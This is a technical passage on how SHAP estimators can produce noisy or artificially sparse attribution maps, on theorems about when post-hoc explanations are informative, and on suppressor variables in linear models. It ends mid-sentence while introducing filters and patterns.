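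A group's attribution can differ from the sum of its members' separate attributions. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature gets 1/3. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a group, the group gets 1/2 instead of 2/3, and $x_3$ gets the other 1/2. Splitting the group's credit equally then gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ 1/4 each. Sundararajan and Najmi use this example to criticise Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer. Deep SHAP would give $x_1$ the larger share in a network that multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, although that network computes the same function.

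When features are grouped, Shapley values measure each group's contribution instead of each feature's, so whoever chooses the groups decides which features are credited together and which separately. The values also don't show how credit is divided within a group. A patch of a hundred pixels can get the same attribution whether one pixel determines the output or all hundred are needed.

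## How SHAP estimators add noise or force features to zero

SHAP software estimates Shapley values by evaluating the model on a small fraction of the possible feature subsets, or by replacing the Shapley formula with a faster calculation. Either shortcut can make an attribution map noisy or sparse when the exact map is neither.

### When exact values are feasible

Without shortcuts, an exact calculation needs the model's output for all $2^d$ coalitions, which are the subsets of features treated as known. At a thousand coalitions a second, that takes about a second for 10 features, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40.

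Some models allow a much faster calculation. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output, and no harder. SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average output, so the average can be calculated from the SHAP values and the prediction. To calculate SHAP values from average outputs, the proof shifts the features' probabilities towards the values in the input by several different amounts and computes the average output each time. Solving the resulting linear equations gives the total of $v(S)$ over all coalitions of each size, which is enough to calculate the SHAP values.

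The average output is easy to compute for linear regression and for a single decision tree. For logistic regression and for networks with sigmoid activations, computing it is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. No known algorithm does this in polynomial time.

A small change to a model's output can make its SHAP values hard to compute. An additive model sums a separate function of each feature. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that if each feature has a short list of possible values, computing SHAP values for that sum takes polynomial time, but computing them for a class label obtained by thresholding the sum is #P-hard. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that the problem is tractable for one decision tree but hard for a vote among many. Limiting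 the number of trees makes it tractable again, but limiting their size does not.

Conditional SHAP is harder still. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that it is intractable even for trivial classifiers if the features are independent only within each class. It is also #P-hard when the distribution consists of the rows in a dataset.

These results concern exact values in the worst case. An approximation can still take little compute if a feature's contribution is similar across coalitions.

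### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling averages each feature's contribution over $m$ random orderings of the features instead of all $d!$. For each ordering, it starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. This takes $d + 1$ model evaluations and yields one sampled contribution per feature. If a feature's sampled contributions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of their average is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$.

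Small attributions are therefore expensive to estimate. Suppose a feature has a true attribution of 0.001 and its sampled contributions have a standard deviation of 0.02. A standard error of one tenth of the attribution requires

$$m = \left(\frac{0.02}{0.0001}\right)^2 = 40{,}000$$

orderings. With 1,000 features, that is about 40 million model evaluations for one prediction. With only 10 orderings, the standard error is 0.006, or six times the attribution. If all 1,000 features were like this one, the exact attributions would sum to 1, but the absolute values of the estimates would sum to about 5.

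The efficiency property holds within each ordering, so the estimates have the correct sum however noisy they are, and checking the sum cannot detect the noise.

Sampling can also make a map too sparse. In an AND of 100 features, each feature's exact attribution is 0.01, but each sampled ordering gives credit only to its last feature. At least 90 features therefore still have an attribution of zero after 10 orderings, and about 37 do after 100. For $d$ features, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the attribution takes about $100d$ orderings of $d + 1$ evaluations each, so ten times as many features need about a hundred times as many evaluations.

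SHAP values for the AND are hard to estimate because its features interact. In an additive function, a feature makes the same contribution in every ordering, so a single ordering gives exact values for a fixed baseline, even with thousands of features. If features interact only in pairs, averaging one ordering and its reverse also gives exact values, because each feature's partner is present in one pass and absent in the other.

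### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP itself, estimates all the attributions at once by regression. It draws a set of coalitions, computes $v(S)$ for each and chooses the attributions that minimise

$$\sum_S \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

under the condition that they sum to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$. If the regression includes every coalition, the solution is the exact Shapley values. In the small network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the coalitions {1} and {2} have outputs of 2 and 1 and equal weights. Attributions of 2 and 1 would fit both, but they sum to 3 and the total has to be 2. The regression therefore takes 0.5 off each and returns (1.5, 0.5).

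When KernelSHAP samples only some of the coalitions, it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model is $x_1 x_2$ with an unused third feature $x_3$, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is zero. The exact SHAP values are (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the sample contains only {1} and {2}, the model outputs 0 for both, so the regression assigns 0 to $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the full output of 1 to $x_3$.

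Adding the complement of each coalition, here {2, 3} and {1, 3}, restores the correct answer. The R package *kernelshap* uses this paired sampling, and by default it computes exact values for up to eight features. Pairing removes only the error from interactions between two features, so unused features can still receive credit when three or more features interact.

The documentation for the Python library SHAP gives the default number of samples as $2d + 2048$, where $d$ is the number of features. When $d$ is large, this is a very small fraction of the $2^d$ possible feature subsets.

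| Features | Default samples | Possible coalitions | Samples per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,068 | 1,024 | all coalitions covered |
| 20 | 2,088 | 1,048,576 | 104 |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 image) | 3,616 | about $10^{236}$ | 4.6 |
| 50,176 (a 224 × 224 image) | 102,400 | more than $10^{15{,}000}$ | 2.0 |

For large images, the regression has only about two equations per unknown, so the fitted attributions absorb much of the variation that interactions cause.

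The background data add a separate error. KernelSHAP fills in missing features from a set of background rows, and for larger problems the documentation suggests using a single reference value or a summary made by clustering. In a linear model, attributions depend on the distance from the background average, and with 100 randomly chosen rows that average is typically off by a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. A feature at its true average should get an attribution of zero, but it gets a small positive or negative one instead. Sampling more coalitions doesn't reduce this error, and averaging attributions over a dataset doesn't cancel it, because every prediction uses the same background rows.

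### The ten-feature default

By default, KernelSHAP also sets some attributions to exactly zero. It first fits a regression with an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the attributions and pushes weak ones to zero. It then fits the final regression with only the remaining features and gives the others zero.

SHAP has kept ten features by default since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025 (*Release notes*, 2026). Earlier versions selected features only if the samples covered less than 20% of the coalitions. They used the Akaike information criterion, which weighs the quality of the fit against the number of features, so the number kept could vary with the model. A default map of a 784-pixel image now has at least 774 zeros, whatever the network computes.

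When a model averages 100 features, the default setting sets 90 attributions to zero and raises the other ten from 0.01 to about 0.1 each, because the attributions must still sum to 1. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.9, and the entropy falls from 6.6 to 3.3 bits. Since the features are tied, sampling noise determines which ten appear in the map.

This default can easily mislead a study of dataset complexity. At most 50% of features can have nonzero attributions when there are 20 features, and at most 1% when there are 1,000, so maps look sparser as features are added even if the model uses them all equally. Users can raise the number of features selected or turn the selection off. In Alibi, another explanation library, setting `l1_reg` to 0 or `False` disables it, according to Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation.

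### Estimators that use the model's structure

TreeSHAP (Lundberg et al., 2020) avoids sampling coalitions by following all of them down a decision tree at once. For boosted trees, it explains the numerical score. This score is a sum over trees, so TreeSHAP can process each tree separately and add the results. The hardness result for votes doesn't apply to this score. The interventional version computes exact SHAP values for the chosen background rows.

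The path-dependent version needs no background rows. When a split tests a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each. This only approximates conditional SHAP. Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example where it fails, and their hardness result for datasets implies that, under standard assumptions, no modification can make it exact in polynomial time.

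Path-dependent TreeSHAP's approximation can produce sparse attribution maps that depend on the order of the splits. Suppose a tree computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$ by testing $x_1$ first, then testing $x_2$ only if $x_1 = 1$. In the training data, each feature is 1 half the time and the two almost always agree. At (1, 1), path-dependent TreeSHAP gives about 0.5 to $x_1$ and about 0 to $x_2$, because nearly every training example that reaches the second split has $x_2 = 1$. A tree that tests $x_2$ first computes the same function, but the two attributions are swapped. Interventional and conditional SHAP both give each feature about 0.25 for either tree. Deeper trees have more splits whose outcomes are almost determined by earlier splits, so this error can occur in more places.

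DeepSHAP, which is designed for neural networks, runs the network on the input and on a baseline. For each neuron, it divides the change in activation by the change in total input. It then passes these ratios backwards in place of slopes and averages the results over several baselines. In a ReLU network without biases, DeepSHAP with a zero baseline is identical to LRP-0, so cancelling contributions produce the same noise. For the small network, it returns (2, 0) instead of the exact (1.5, 0.5). Running it longer doesn't correct this error, because it never evaluates mixed inputs such as (0, 1).

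GradientSHAP picks random points on straight lines between the input and randomly chosen baselines. It multiplies the gradient at each point by the difference between input and baseline, then averages the products. With more samples, the result converges to an average of Integrated Gradients. For the small network, it again gives (2, 0).

The irregular slopes of deep networks also affect GradientSHAP because it uses gradients, so on the zigzag function it converges as slowly as other methods that average gradients. Unlike permutation sampling, GradientSHAP produces attributions that sum only approximately to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$, and a large gap indicates that it needs more samples.

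### Exact values for products

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, avoid sampling for models whose output is a product of one factor per feature, or a weighted sum of such products. In the simplest case, a known feature contributes a factor $u_j$ and a missing one contributes 1. The Shapley value is then

$$\phi_i = (u_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \ne i}\bigl(1 - t + t\,u_j\bigr)\,dt .$$

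Here each of the other features is present with probability $t$, so its expected factor is $1 - t + t\,u_j$. Averaging over $t$ gives each coalition its Shapley weight. With factors of 2 and 3, the first feature gets $\int_0^1 (1 + 2t)\,dt = 2$ and the second gets $2\int_0^1 (1 + t)\,dt = 3$. These attributions sum to 5, the difference between the full product of 6 and the empty product of 1.

The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $d - 1$, so a weighted sum of its values at $d/2$ well-chosen points gives the integral exactly. Far fewer points often give a very small error. With 1,000 features and a tolerance of 0.000001, QuadraSHAP's largest error on a kernel regression model was $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$ on a CPU and $3.4 \times 10^{-8}$ on a GPU. The CPU calculation took a median of 0.055 seconds, compared with 79.4 seconds for an earlier exact method. If sampled contributions had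 a standard deviation of 0.02, sampling would require about $2 \times 10^{16}$ orderings to reach a standard error of $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$.

This accuracy depends on the product structure, which tree ensembles and several regression models have but ordinary neural networks generally lack. Logistic regression has it if the output is the odds, but not if it is the probability. The guarantee also doesn't cover the error from using a limited number of background rows, which could easily be much larger than $10^{-10}$.

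### Superpixels and partition trees

For images, users often group the features into *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. With 50 superpixels, KernelSHAP's default budget provides 43 coalitions per feature, compared with about two for individual pixels. But every pixel in a patch gets the same colour in the heatmap, and the patches tend to follow the edges of objects, so a neat outline of a dog may come from the segmentation rather than the classifier.

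The partition explainer instead splits the image into two regions, divides the credit between them, and then splits those regions further. The results are *Owen values*, a variant of Shapley values for players in nested groups. When the evaluation budget runs out, the software spreads each remaining region's credit evenly over its pixels. If one pixel accounts for all of a remaining 16 × 16 region's credit of 1, each of the 256 pixels still gets about 0.004.

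The software first splits the regions that have the largest effect on the output. This saves evaluations but can miss contributions that cancel. If one pixel in a region contributes 0.5 and another contributes −0.5, the region's total effect is zero, so it may stay whole and appear blank.

### Recent cases

In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) found that SHAP gave substantial values to unused inputs. They trained small networks, whose neurons send all-or-nothing pulses, to recognise handwritten digits. Some pixels had a weight of zero to every neuron in the hidden layer, so they could not affect the output. The researchers counted a pixel as relevant if its SHAP value was further from zero than a fixed threshold.

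| Samples | Pixels marked relevant that had no connection | Mean computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57.45% | 4.7 s |
| 100,000 | 46.34% | 38.3 s |
| 1,000,000 | 36.95% | 173.6 s |

The three percentages average 47%, the paper's headline figure. This figure depends on the threshold and the sample sizes, so it is not a general error rate for SHAP. Because exact interventional values for these pixels would all be zero, the estimation must have introduced the error.

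Kar and colleagues used the SHAP library but don't name the explainer or give the threshold's value. KernelSHAP is a plausible source of the nonzero attributions to unconnected pixels, because it can give credit to unused features and its errors shrink with more samples. The partition explainer could also have produced them if unconnected pixels shared regions with connected ones. Random variation in the network's input could be the cause too, since some of the networks convert images into random pulse trains. If each evaluation repeated the conversion, the output could change even when the pixels didn't. Permutation sampling, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP would all have given the unconnected pixels zero if the input encoding had been fixed.

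*On the explainability of max-plus neural networks* (Enaieh, Fercoq and García Pedrero, 2026) reports SHAP maps for a small network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays of 28 × 28 pixels. Isolated pixels dominated the maps, sometimes at the edge of the image. The maps still scored well on faithfulness. As the researchers replaced pixels with grey, starting with the highest-ranked, the average predicted probability was 0.504. They considered values near 0.5 good and 0.8 the score of a meaningless map.

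That score suggests that the network responded to the highlighted pixels, so the maps may be sparse because of the model and not the estimator. But greying out pixels in a random order would also lower the probability, and Enaieh and colleagues report no score for that comparison. They also don't name the explainer, so the ten-feature default remains a possible cause.

Partition maps that didn't fit the predicted class probably have a different explanation. *Machine-learning—enabled interpretation of tribological deformation patterns in large-scale MD data* (Ehrich, May and Eder, 2025) describes a network trained to classify how simulated copper–nickel alloys deform under friction. Its inputs were an image of the material's structure and metadata such as pressure and nickel content. In many cases, the regions that SHAP marked as influential did not match the class that the network predicted.

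To save computing time, the researchers kept the metadata fixed while they masked parts of the image. The map therefore explains only the difference the image makes once the metadata are known. If the metadata alone give a class a probability of 0.9 and the image lowers it to 0.8, the image attributions correctly sum to −0.1, even though the network predicts that class. For the final state of the material, removing the image hardly changed the network's accuracy, so a mismatch is unsurprising. For intermediate states, accuracy fell by about 40% without either input, so the explanation is less complete.

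### Checking an estimate

Repeating the calculation with different random seeds shows the sampling error. If a feature's attribution averages 0.001 but varies by 0.006 between runs, the map can't show whether the feature raises or lowers the output. Using four times as many samples should roughly halve this variation. If the map's entropy or number of nonzero attributions changes as the number of samples increases, some of the apparent detail or sparsity comes from the sampling.

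Repeated runs don't reveal errors that are the same every time, such as those from DeepSHAP, path-dependent TreeSHAP or a fixed set of background rows. Users can check for background error by drawing new rows, and for the effect of L1 selection by turning it off. They can also combine the features into ten groups, compute the exact Shapley values from all 1,024 coalitions, and check whether KernelSHAP or permutation sampling gives the same values for those groups with fewer model evaluations.

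Another useful test for KernelSHAP is to add an input that the model never receives. Its exact interventional attribution is zero, so any other value is error, and attributions of similar size elsewhere in the map are unreliable. The ten-feature selection has to be off for this test because it may otherwise set the extra input's attribution to zero. The test can't measure noise in permutation sampling, which gives an unused feature exactly zero even when the other attributions are still very noisy.

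## What a single explanation can reveal about a complex function

Even an exact attribution map describes the model at only one input. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved that for some large sets of functions, such a map adds nothing useful to what the prediction alone reveals about the model's behaviour at other inputs.

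### The definition of an informative explanation

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions the model might be, given what we already know about it. For example, $\mathcal{F}$ could contain all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. The prediction at an input $x_0$ rules out every function with a different output there, and the attributions $\phi(f, x_0)$ can rule out more:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \phi(g, x_0) = \phi(f, x_0)\}.$$

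To compare the two sets, Günther and colleagues use *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. We draw $n$ inputs from the data, give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and look for the function in the set that matches the labels best:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right].$$

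If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 for a set that can fit any labels and 0 for a set with only one function. An explanation is *informative* if

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

A gradient is informative about a linear function because it determines the whole function. Suppose we know that $f$ is a straight line through the origin with a slope between −1 and 1, and that inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. For one random point $x$, the best line has a slope of 1 or −1 and scores $|x|$, so the complexity is 0.5 on average. Once we know the gradient at 0, only one line is left, so the complexity is 0.

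An explanation can rule out some functions without reducing the complexity of the remaining functions. The gradient of a decision tree is zero everywhere except at its splits, so a zero gradient at $x_0$ rules out only the trees that split exactly there. Moving such a split slightly gives a tree that fits the random labels equally well, so the complexity stays the same. The definition also excludes explanations that are faithful but empty, such as one that just repeats the prediction.

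### Changing a function around one input

Gradients are not informative about the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof takes any function $g$ with the right prediction and changes it near $x_0$ so that it also has the right gradient:

1. Draw the $n$ random points. With probability 1, none of them is exactly $x_0$.
2. Choose a ball around $x_0$ small enough to contain none of the points.
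3. Replace $g$ with $f$ in the inner half of the ball, keep $g$ outside the ball, and join the two smoothly in between.

The new function has the same gradient as $f$ at $x_0$ and the same values as $g$ at all $n$ points. It therefore fits the random labels exactly as well as $g$ does, so knowing the gradient hasn't reduced the complexity.

The same proof applies to functions that are linear except for tiny, steep wiggles, like the zigzag that made LRP-0 attributions jump between 11 and −9. Such a function is simple on a large scale, but its gradient at $x_0$ describes only the wiggle there.

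### SHAP on deep and shallow trees

This proof doesn't work for SHAP, which uses the model's outputs far from $x_0$. Interventional SHAP values depend on the average output and on the outputs at all inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. But there are still too few attributions to determine those outputs. With 20 features, they provide 20 equations for 1,048,575 unknown averages, one for each subset that omits at least one feature.

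Günther and colleagues prove that exact interventional SHAP values are not informative about single decision trees of unlimited depth, for any tree, input or number of points. In their proof, each random point gets its own tiny box, in which the tree outputs that point's label. Outputs at inputs that share a value with $x_0$ stay the same. The boxes slightly change the average output, and a shift in the output of another region corrects this. If the boxes contain 0.1% of the data and that region contains 10%, the shift is at most 0.02.

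The proof requires continuous features, because otherwise the random points could share values with $x_0$. For example, two images of handwritten digits nearly always have some black pixels in common. The argument therefore doesn't apply directly to such data, although Günther and colleagues say that many of their results hold under weaker assumptions.

SHAP is also not informative about additive models that sum one tree of unlimited depth per feature. This is more surprising because SHAP separates the features' contributions exactly in an additive model. If the model is $\sum_j g_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets $g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$. But this attribution gives only the value of $g_j$ at one point, relative to its average. A deep tree can take almost any values elsewhere and still have the same average.

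SHAP becomes informative for single trees with a fixed maximum depth, provided $n$ is large enough. For example, suppose the data have one feature, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the prediction at 0.1 and its SHAP attribution are both 1. Efficiency then implies that the average output is 0. Without the attribution, a tree with one split could fit the labels +1 at 0.8 and −1 at 0.9 by splitting at 0.85, but its average would be 0.7. To have an average of 0, it has to split at or below 0.5, so it gives 0.8 and 0.9 the same output. A tree with two levels can fit both labels and still average 0, because it has more leaves than these labels require. The attribution would help again if other labels required all of its leaves.

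The proof for shallow trees uses only the sum of the attributions, which reveals the average output. An attribution method that divided the same total equally among all features, whatever the model, would also count as informative by this argument. So the proof doesn't show that SHAP's division of credit among features gives any information about the rest of the tree. The proof also covers only single trees, not forests or boosted trees.

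### What makes an explanation informative

These results depend on both the model and what the user knows about it. A SHAP map of a three-level tree is informative to someone who knows the tree has at most three levels, but not to someone who thinks it could have any depth.

| Explanation | What the user knows about the function | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Linear, with bounded coefficients | Yes |
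| Gradient | Linear except for small wiggles of any steepness | No |
| Gradient | Differentiable, with bounded outputs | No |
| Gradient | Gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate | Yes |
| Interventional SHAP | A single tree of any depth | No |
| Interventional SHAP | A sum of one tree per feature, of any depth | No |
| Interventional SHAP | A single tree with a known maximum depth | Yes, for large enough $n$ |

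Limiting the size of the gradient isn't enough, because a function could still change direction right next to $x_0$. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

$$\bigl|f(y) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)^\top (y - x_0)\bigr| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|y - x_0\|^2 .$$

With $\beta = 2$, the gradient predicts the output at a distance of 0.1 to within 0.01. For a smoothed version of the zigzag, the slope changes by 20 over a distance of 0.001, so $\beta$ is at least 20,000 and the margin of error at a distance of 0.1 is at least 100. The gradient is informative in both cases, but in the second it is useless for predicting outputs 0.1 away. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how informative an explanation is, and leave that to future work.

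A developer can guarantee that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of $x_0$, instead of limiting the whole function. This guarantee, together with a bound on the gradient's size everywhere, makes the gradient informative. The developer has to provide the guarantee with the explanation, because a single gradient doesn't show how quickly the gradient changes nearby.

Correlated features can remove the information that restricting the class of functions would otherwise provide. In one of the paper's examples, two features are always equal, and the function is constant on each cell of a known grid and averages zero. Interventional SHAP also evaluates the function on combinations where the features differ. Changing the outputs for those combinations can produce the required SHAP values without affecting any prediction on real data, so the attributions are not informative.

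Collecting more maps doesn't necessarily help, because in the proofs for gradients and deep trees, the same kind of change works for any finite number of explained inputs. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries auditors need to check whether a pool of predictions and explanations is consistent.

### What follows for LRP

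Günther and colleagues' gradient result seems to extend to LRP-0 in ReLU networks, where LRP-0 equals gradient × input. This is an inference, since their paper doesn't analyse LRP. Anyone who knows the input and the gradient can calculate the LRP-0 map, so the map can't rule out more functions than the gradient does.

The proof for gradients assumes differentiable functions, and ReLU networks are not differentiable at their kinks. But a large enough ReLU network can compute any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces. It can therefore do what the proof requires, which is to match one such function close to $x_0$ and another everywhere else, with a narrow ramp between them.

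A single explanation could reveal more about a function if we knew more about the network. For linear models, *Explainable AI needs formalization* cites a proof that LRP reduces to the model's weights. We can recover each weight from an LRP-0 map by dividing the attribution by its input, unless the input is zero. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are informative about piecewise linear functions if we know where the pieces are.

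For a real network we usually don't know that, and there can be many pieces. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023), which studies the Rademacher complexity of models with constraints on their gradients, notes that the gradient of a two-layer network with $m$ hidden neurons is constant on each of up to $2^m$ regions. That is up to 1,024 for 10 neurons and about $10^{60}$ for 200.

Other LRP rules need their own proofs. LRP-z+ can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, so the definition would have to compare networks instead of functions. Because a network can be rewired without changing its function, these maps may restrict the function even less, but this has not been proved.

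### Tests of local behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether attributions can answer specific questions about a model. One question, about recourse, is whether raising a feature would raise the output, as a rejected loan applicant might want to know. Another is whether the output depends on a suspicious feature at all.

Their main theorems cover methods that are *complete* (another name for efficient) and *linear*, meaning that the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of the attributions for each function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorems also assume a moderately rich set of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, no test based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

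A feature can have the same attribution in two functions that respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Let $f(x) = x$, and let $g$ rise from 0 at $x = 0$ with a slope of 1.5 until $x = 0.8$, then fall with a slope of −1. Both functions output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. Yet raising $x$ slightly from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. A test based only on the attribution cannot distinguish the two functions. If it predicts an increase with probability $p$, it is right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - p$, so its average accuracy over the two is always 1/2. Linearity extends the problem to sums of such functions over many features.

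An attribution of zero can be misleading in the same way. If a function rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$, the feature gets zero attribution there, although the function's slope is −1. That map is too sparse for the question about suspicious features.

Bilodeau and colleagues find that the plain gradient can succeed on very local tasks where SHAP fails. LRP-0 also distinguishes $f$ from $g$. It gives the input an attribution of 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, where the biases receive the remaining 2. An LRP rule that passes all the relevance to the input can't distinguish them, because the only feature has to receive the whole output of 1 in both cases. As with the zigzag, though, LRP-0 is reliable only for small changes.

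The theorems don't rule out answering these questions by other means. Running the model at $x = 1.1$ gives 1.1 for $f$ and 0.9 for $g$, which answers the recourse question for that change. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated queries work for models whose outputs change at a limited rate. If the output changes by at most 1.5 per unit of input and the queries are 0.01 apart, every output in between is within 0.0075 of a measured one. SHAP still can't answer these questions under the same limit, because $f$ and $g$ both satisfy it and get the same attribution.

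*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features can fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. The AND of 100 features seems to have a similar problem, because a single score for the whole group would describe it better than 100 attributions of 0.01 each.

Shapley values can also recover more complicated models if they include scores for combinations of features. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a report on a talk by von Luxburg, discusses Shapley values that include interactions between up to a chosen number of features. These recover an additive model with interaction terms if none of its interactions involves more features than that number.

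### Whether trained networks are that irregular

One objection to the results of Günther and colleagues is that the functions in their proofs don't resemble trained models. A network trained on real labels probably doesn't have a separate tiny box or a sudden bump for every random point. If we could limit $\mathcal{F}$ to functions that training is likely to produce, an attribution map might be informative after all.

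Günther and colleagues cite work showing that image classifiers can have low curvature and still be accurate, but those networks were trained to have low curvature. They also note that the gradients of unconstrained image models are often noisy. A user who wants to rely on this kind of regularity therefore needs evidence that the particular network has it.

The objection is weaker against Bilodeau and colleagues. Their functions $f$ and $g$ are quite regular, with slopes no steeper than 1.5 and only one bend between them. The paper also has an average-case result, though any average depends on how likely each function is assumed to be. More importantly, the researchers tested trained networks, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. This is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice for questions about local behaviour. They didn't test LRP, and the experiments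 don't show how far a map narrows down the functions that training is likely to produce.

### Correct but uninformative maps

An attribution map can be correct but uninformative. In an additive model of deep trees, SHAP gives each feature's exact contribution relative to that feature's average contribution. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods, including KernelSHAP and gradient × input, all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. Such an approximation can be accurate within its neighbourhood without revealing anything about the function elsewhere.

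Günther and colleagues argue that useful explanations should reflect how the function behaves at related inputs, and that a formal framework can hardly judge explanations in isolation. They are responding in advance to the criticism that an explanation only has to account for one decision. They also doubt that current methods are suitable for auditing or for fulfilling the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act, unless developers add guarantees about the model.

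That claim seems right when people want to act on an explanation, but too strong when they only want to know how the score was calculated. With an additive model of deep trees, the map can show a rejected loan applicant exactly how much their income lowered the score compared with the average, but not whether earning slightly more would have raised it.

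## Why attributions can disagree with patterns in the data

An attribution map that describes a model perfectly can still mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. This happens even with linear models, because a model can improve its predictions by using a feature that has no statistical link to the target. Such a feature, called a *suppressor variable*, helps the model cancel noise in another feature.

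*Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. Age then improves the predictions, even though it does not predict the disease on its own.

### A suppressor worked by hand

Suppose an instrument records a signal $s$ with a disturbance $d$ added, and a second instrument records only the disturbance:

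$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The signal and the disturbance are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is $s$, which the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ predicts perfectly. The best linear model that uses only $x_1$ leaves half the variance of $s$ unexplained, and a model that uses only $x_2$ can't predict $s$ at all.

At $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the prediction is 1. LRP-0 multiplies each input by its weight and gives (4, −3). Interventional SHAP gives the same map because both features average zero. The suppressor receives 43% of the absolute attribution. If the disturbance $d$ were 30, the prediction would still be 1, but the map would be (31, −30). Large attributions that cancel can therefore come from noise in the data, even in a one-layer model with no interactions.

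Conditional SHAP takes the link between the two features into account, so we might expect it to solve the problem. Its value function has four values:

- With nothing known, the expected output is 0.
- With only $x_1 = 4$ known, it is 2, because $s$ and $d$ vary equally and each accounts for half of $x_1$ on average.
- With only $x_2 = 3$ known, it is 0.
- With both known, it is 1.

Adding $x_1$ changes the expected output by 2 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, for an average of 1.5. Adding $x_2$ changes it by 0 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes second, for an average of −0.5. The change of −1 occurs because, once we know that $x_1$ is 4, learning that the disturbance is 3 lowers our estimate of the signal from 2 to 1. The attribution map is (1.5, −0.5), so the suppressor gets a smaller but nonzero attribution.

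In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a similar two-class problem. Both versions of SHAP gave the suppressor a nonzero attribution whenever the noise in the two features was correlated.

The LRP rules differ on the two-instrument example:

| Method | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
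|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 and interventional SHAP | 4 | −3 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| LRP-z+ | 1 | 0 |

LRP-z+ gives the suppressor zero only because its weight is negative. If the second instrument had recorded $5 - d$, the equivalent model would be $x_1 + x_2 - 5$, and LRP-z+ would give (0.67, 0.33).

Wilming and colleagues found a value function that gives the suppressor an attribution of zero. It measures how much of the target's variance each feature accounts for in the trained model, so it describes the whole dataset instead of one prediction. The zero also depends on using the same trained model for every subset of features. If we retrain for each subset in the example, $x_1$ alone explains 50% of the variance, $x_2$ alone explains none and the two together explain all of it. The Shapley values are then 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for the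 suppressor, $x_2$.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for linear models of brain-imaging data. They distinguished a model's *filter*, the weights that extract the signal, from its *pattern*, which is how the signal appears in the data. In the example, the filter is $w = (1, -1)$. The pattern is $a = (1, 0)$, because raising the signal by 1 raises $x_1$ by 1 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged.

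We can calculate the pattern from the filter and the covariances of the features, $\Sigma_x$:

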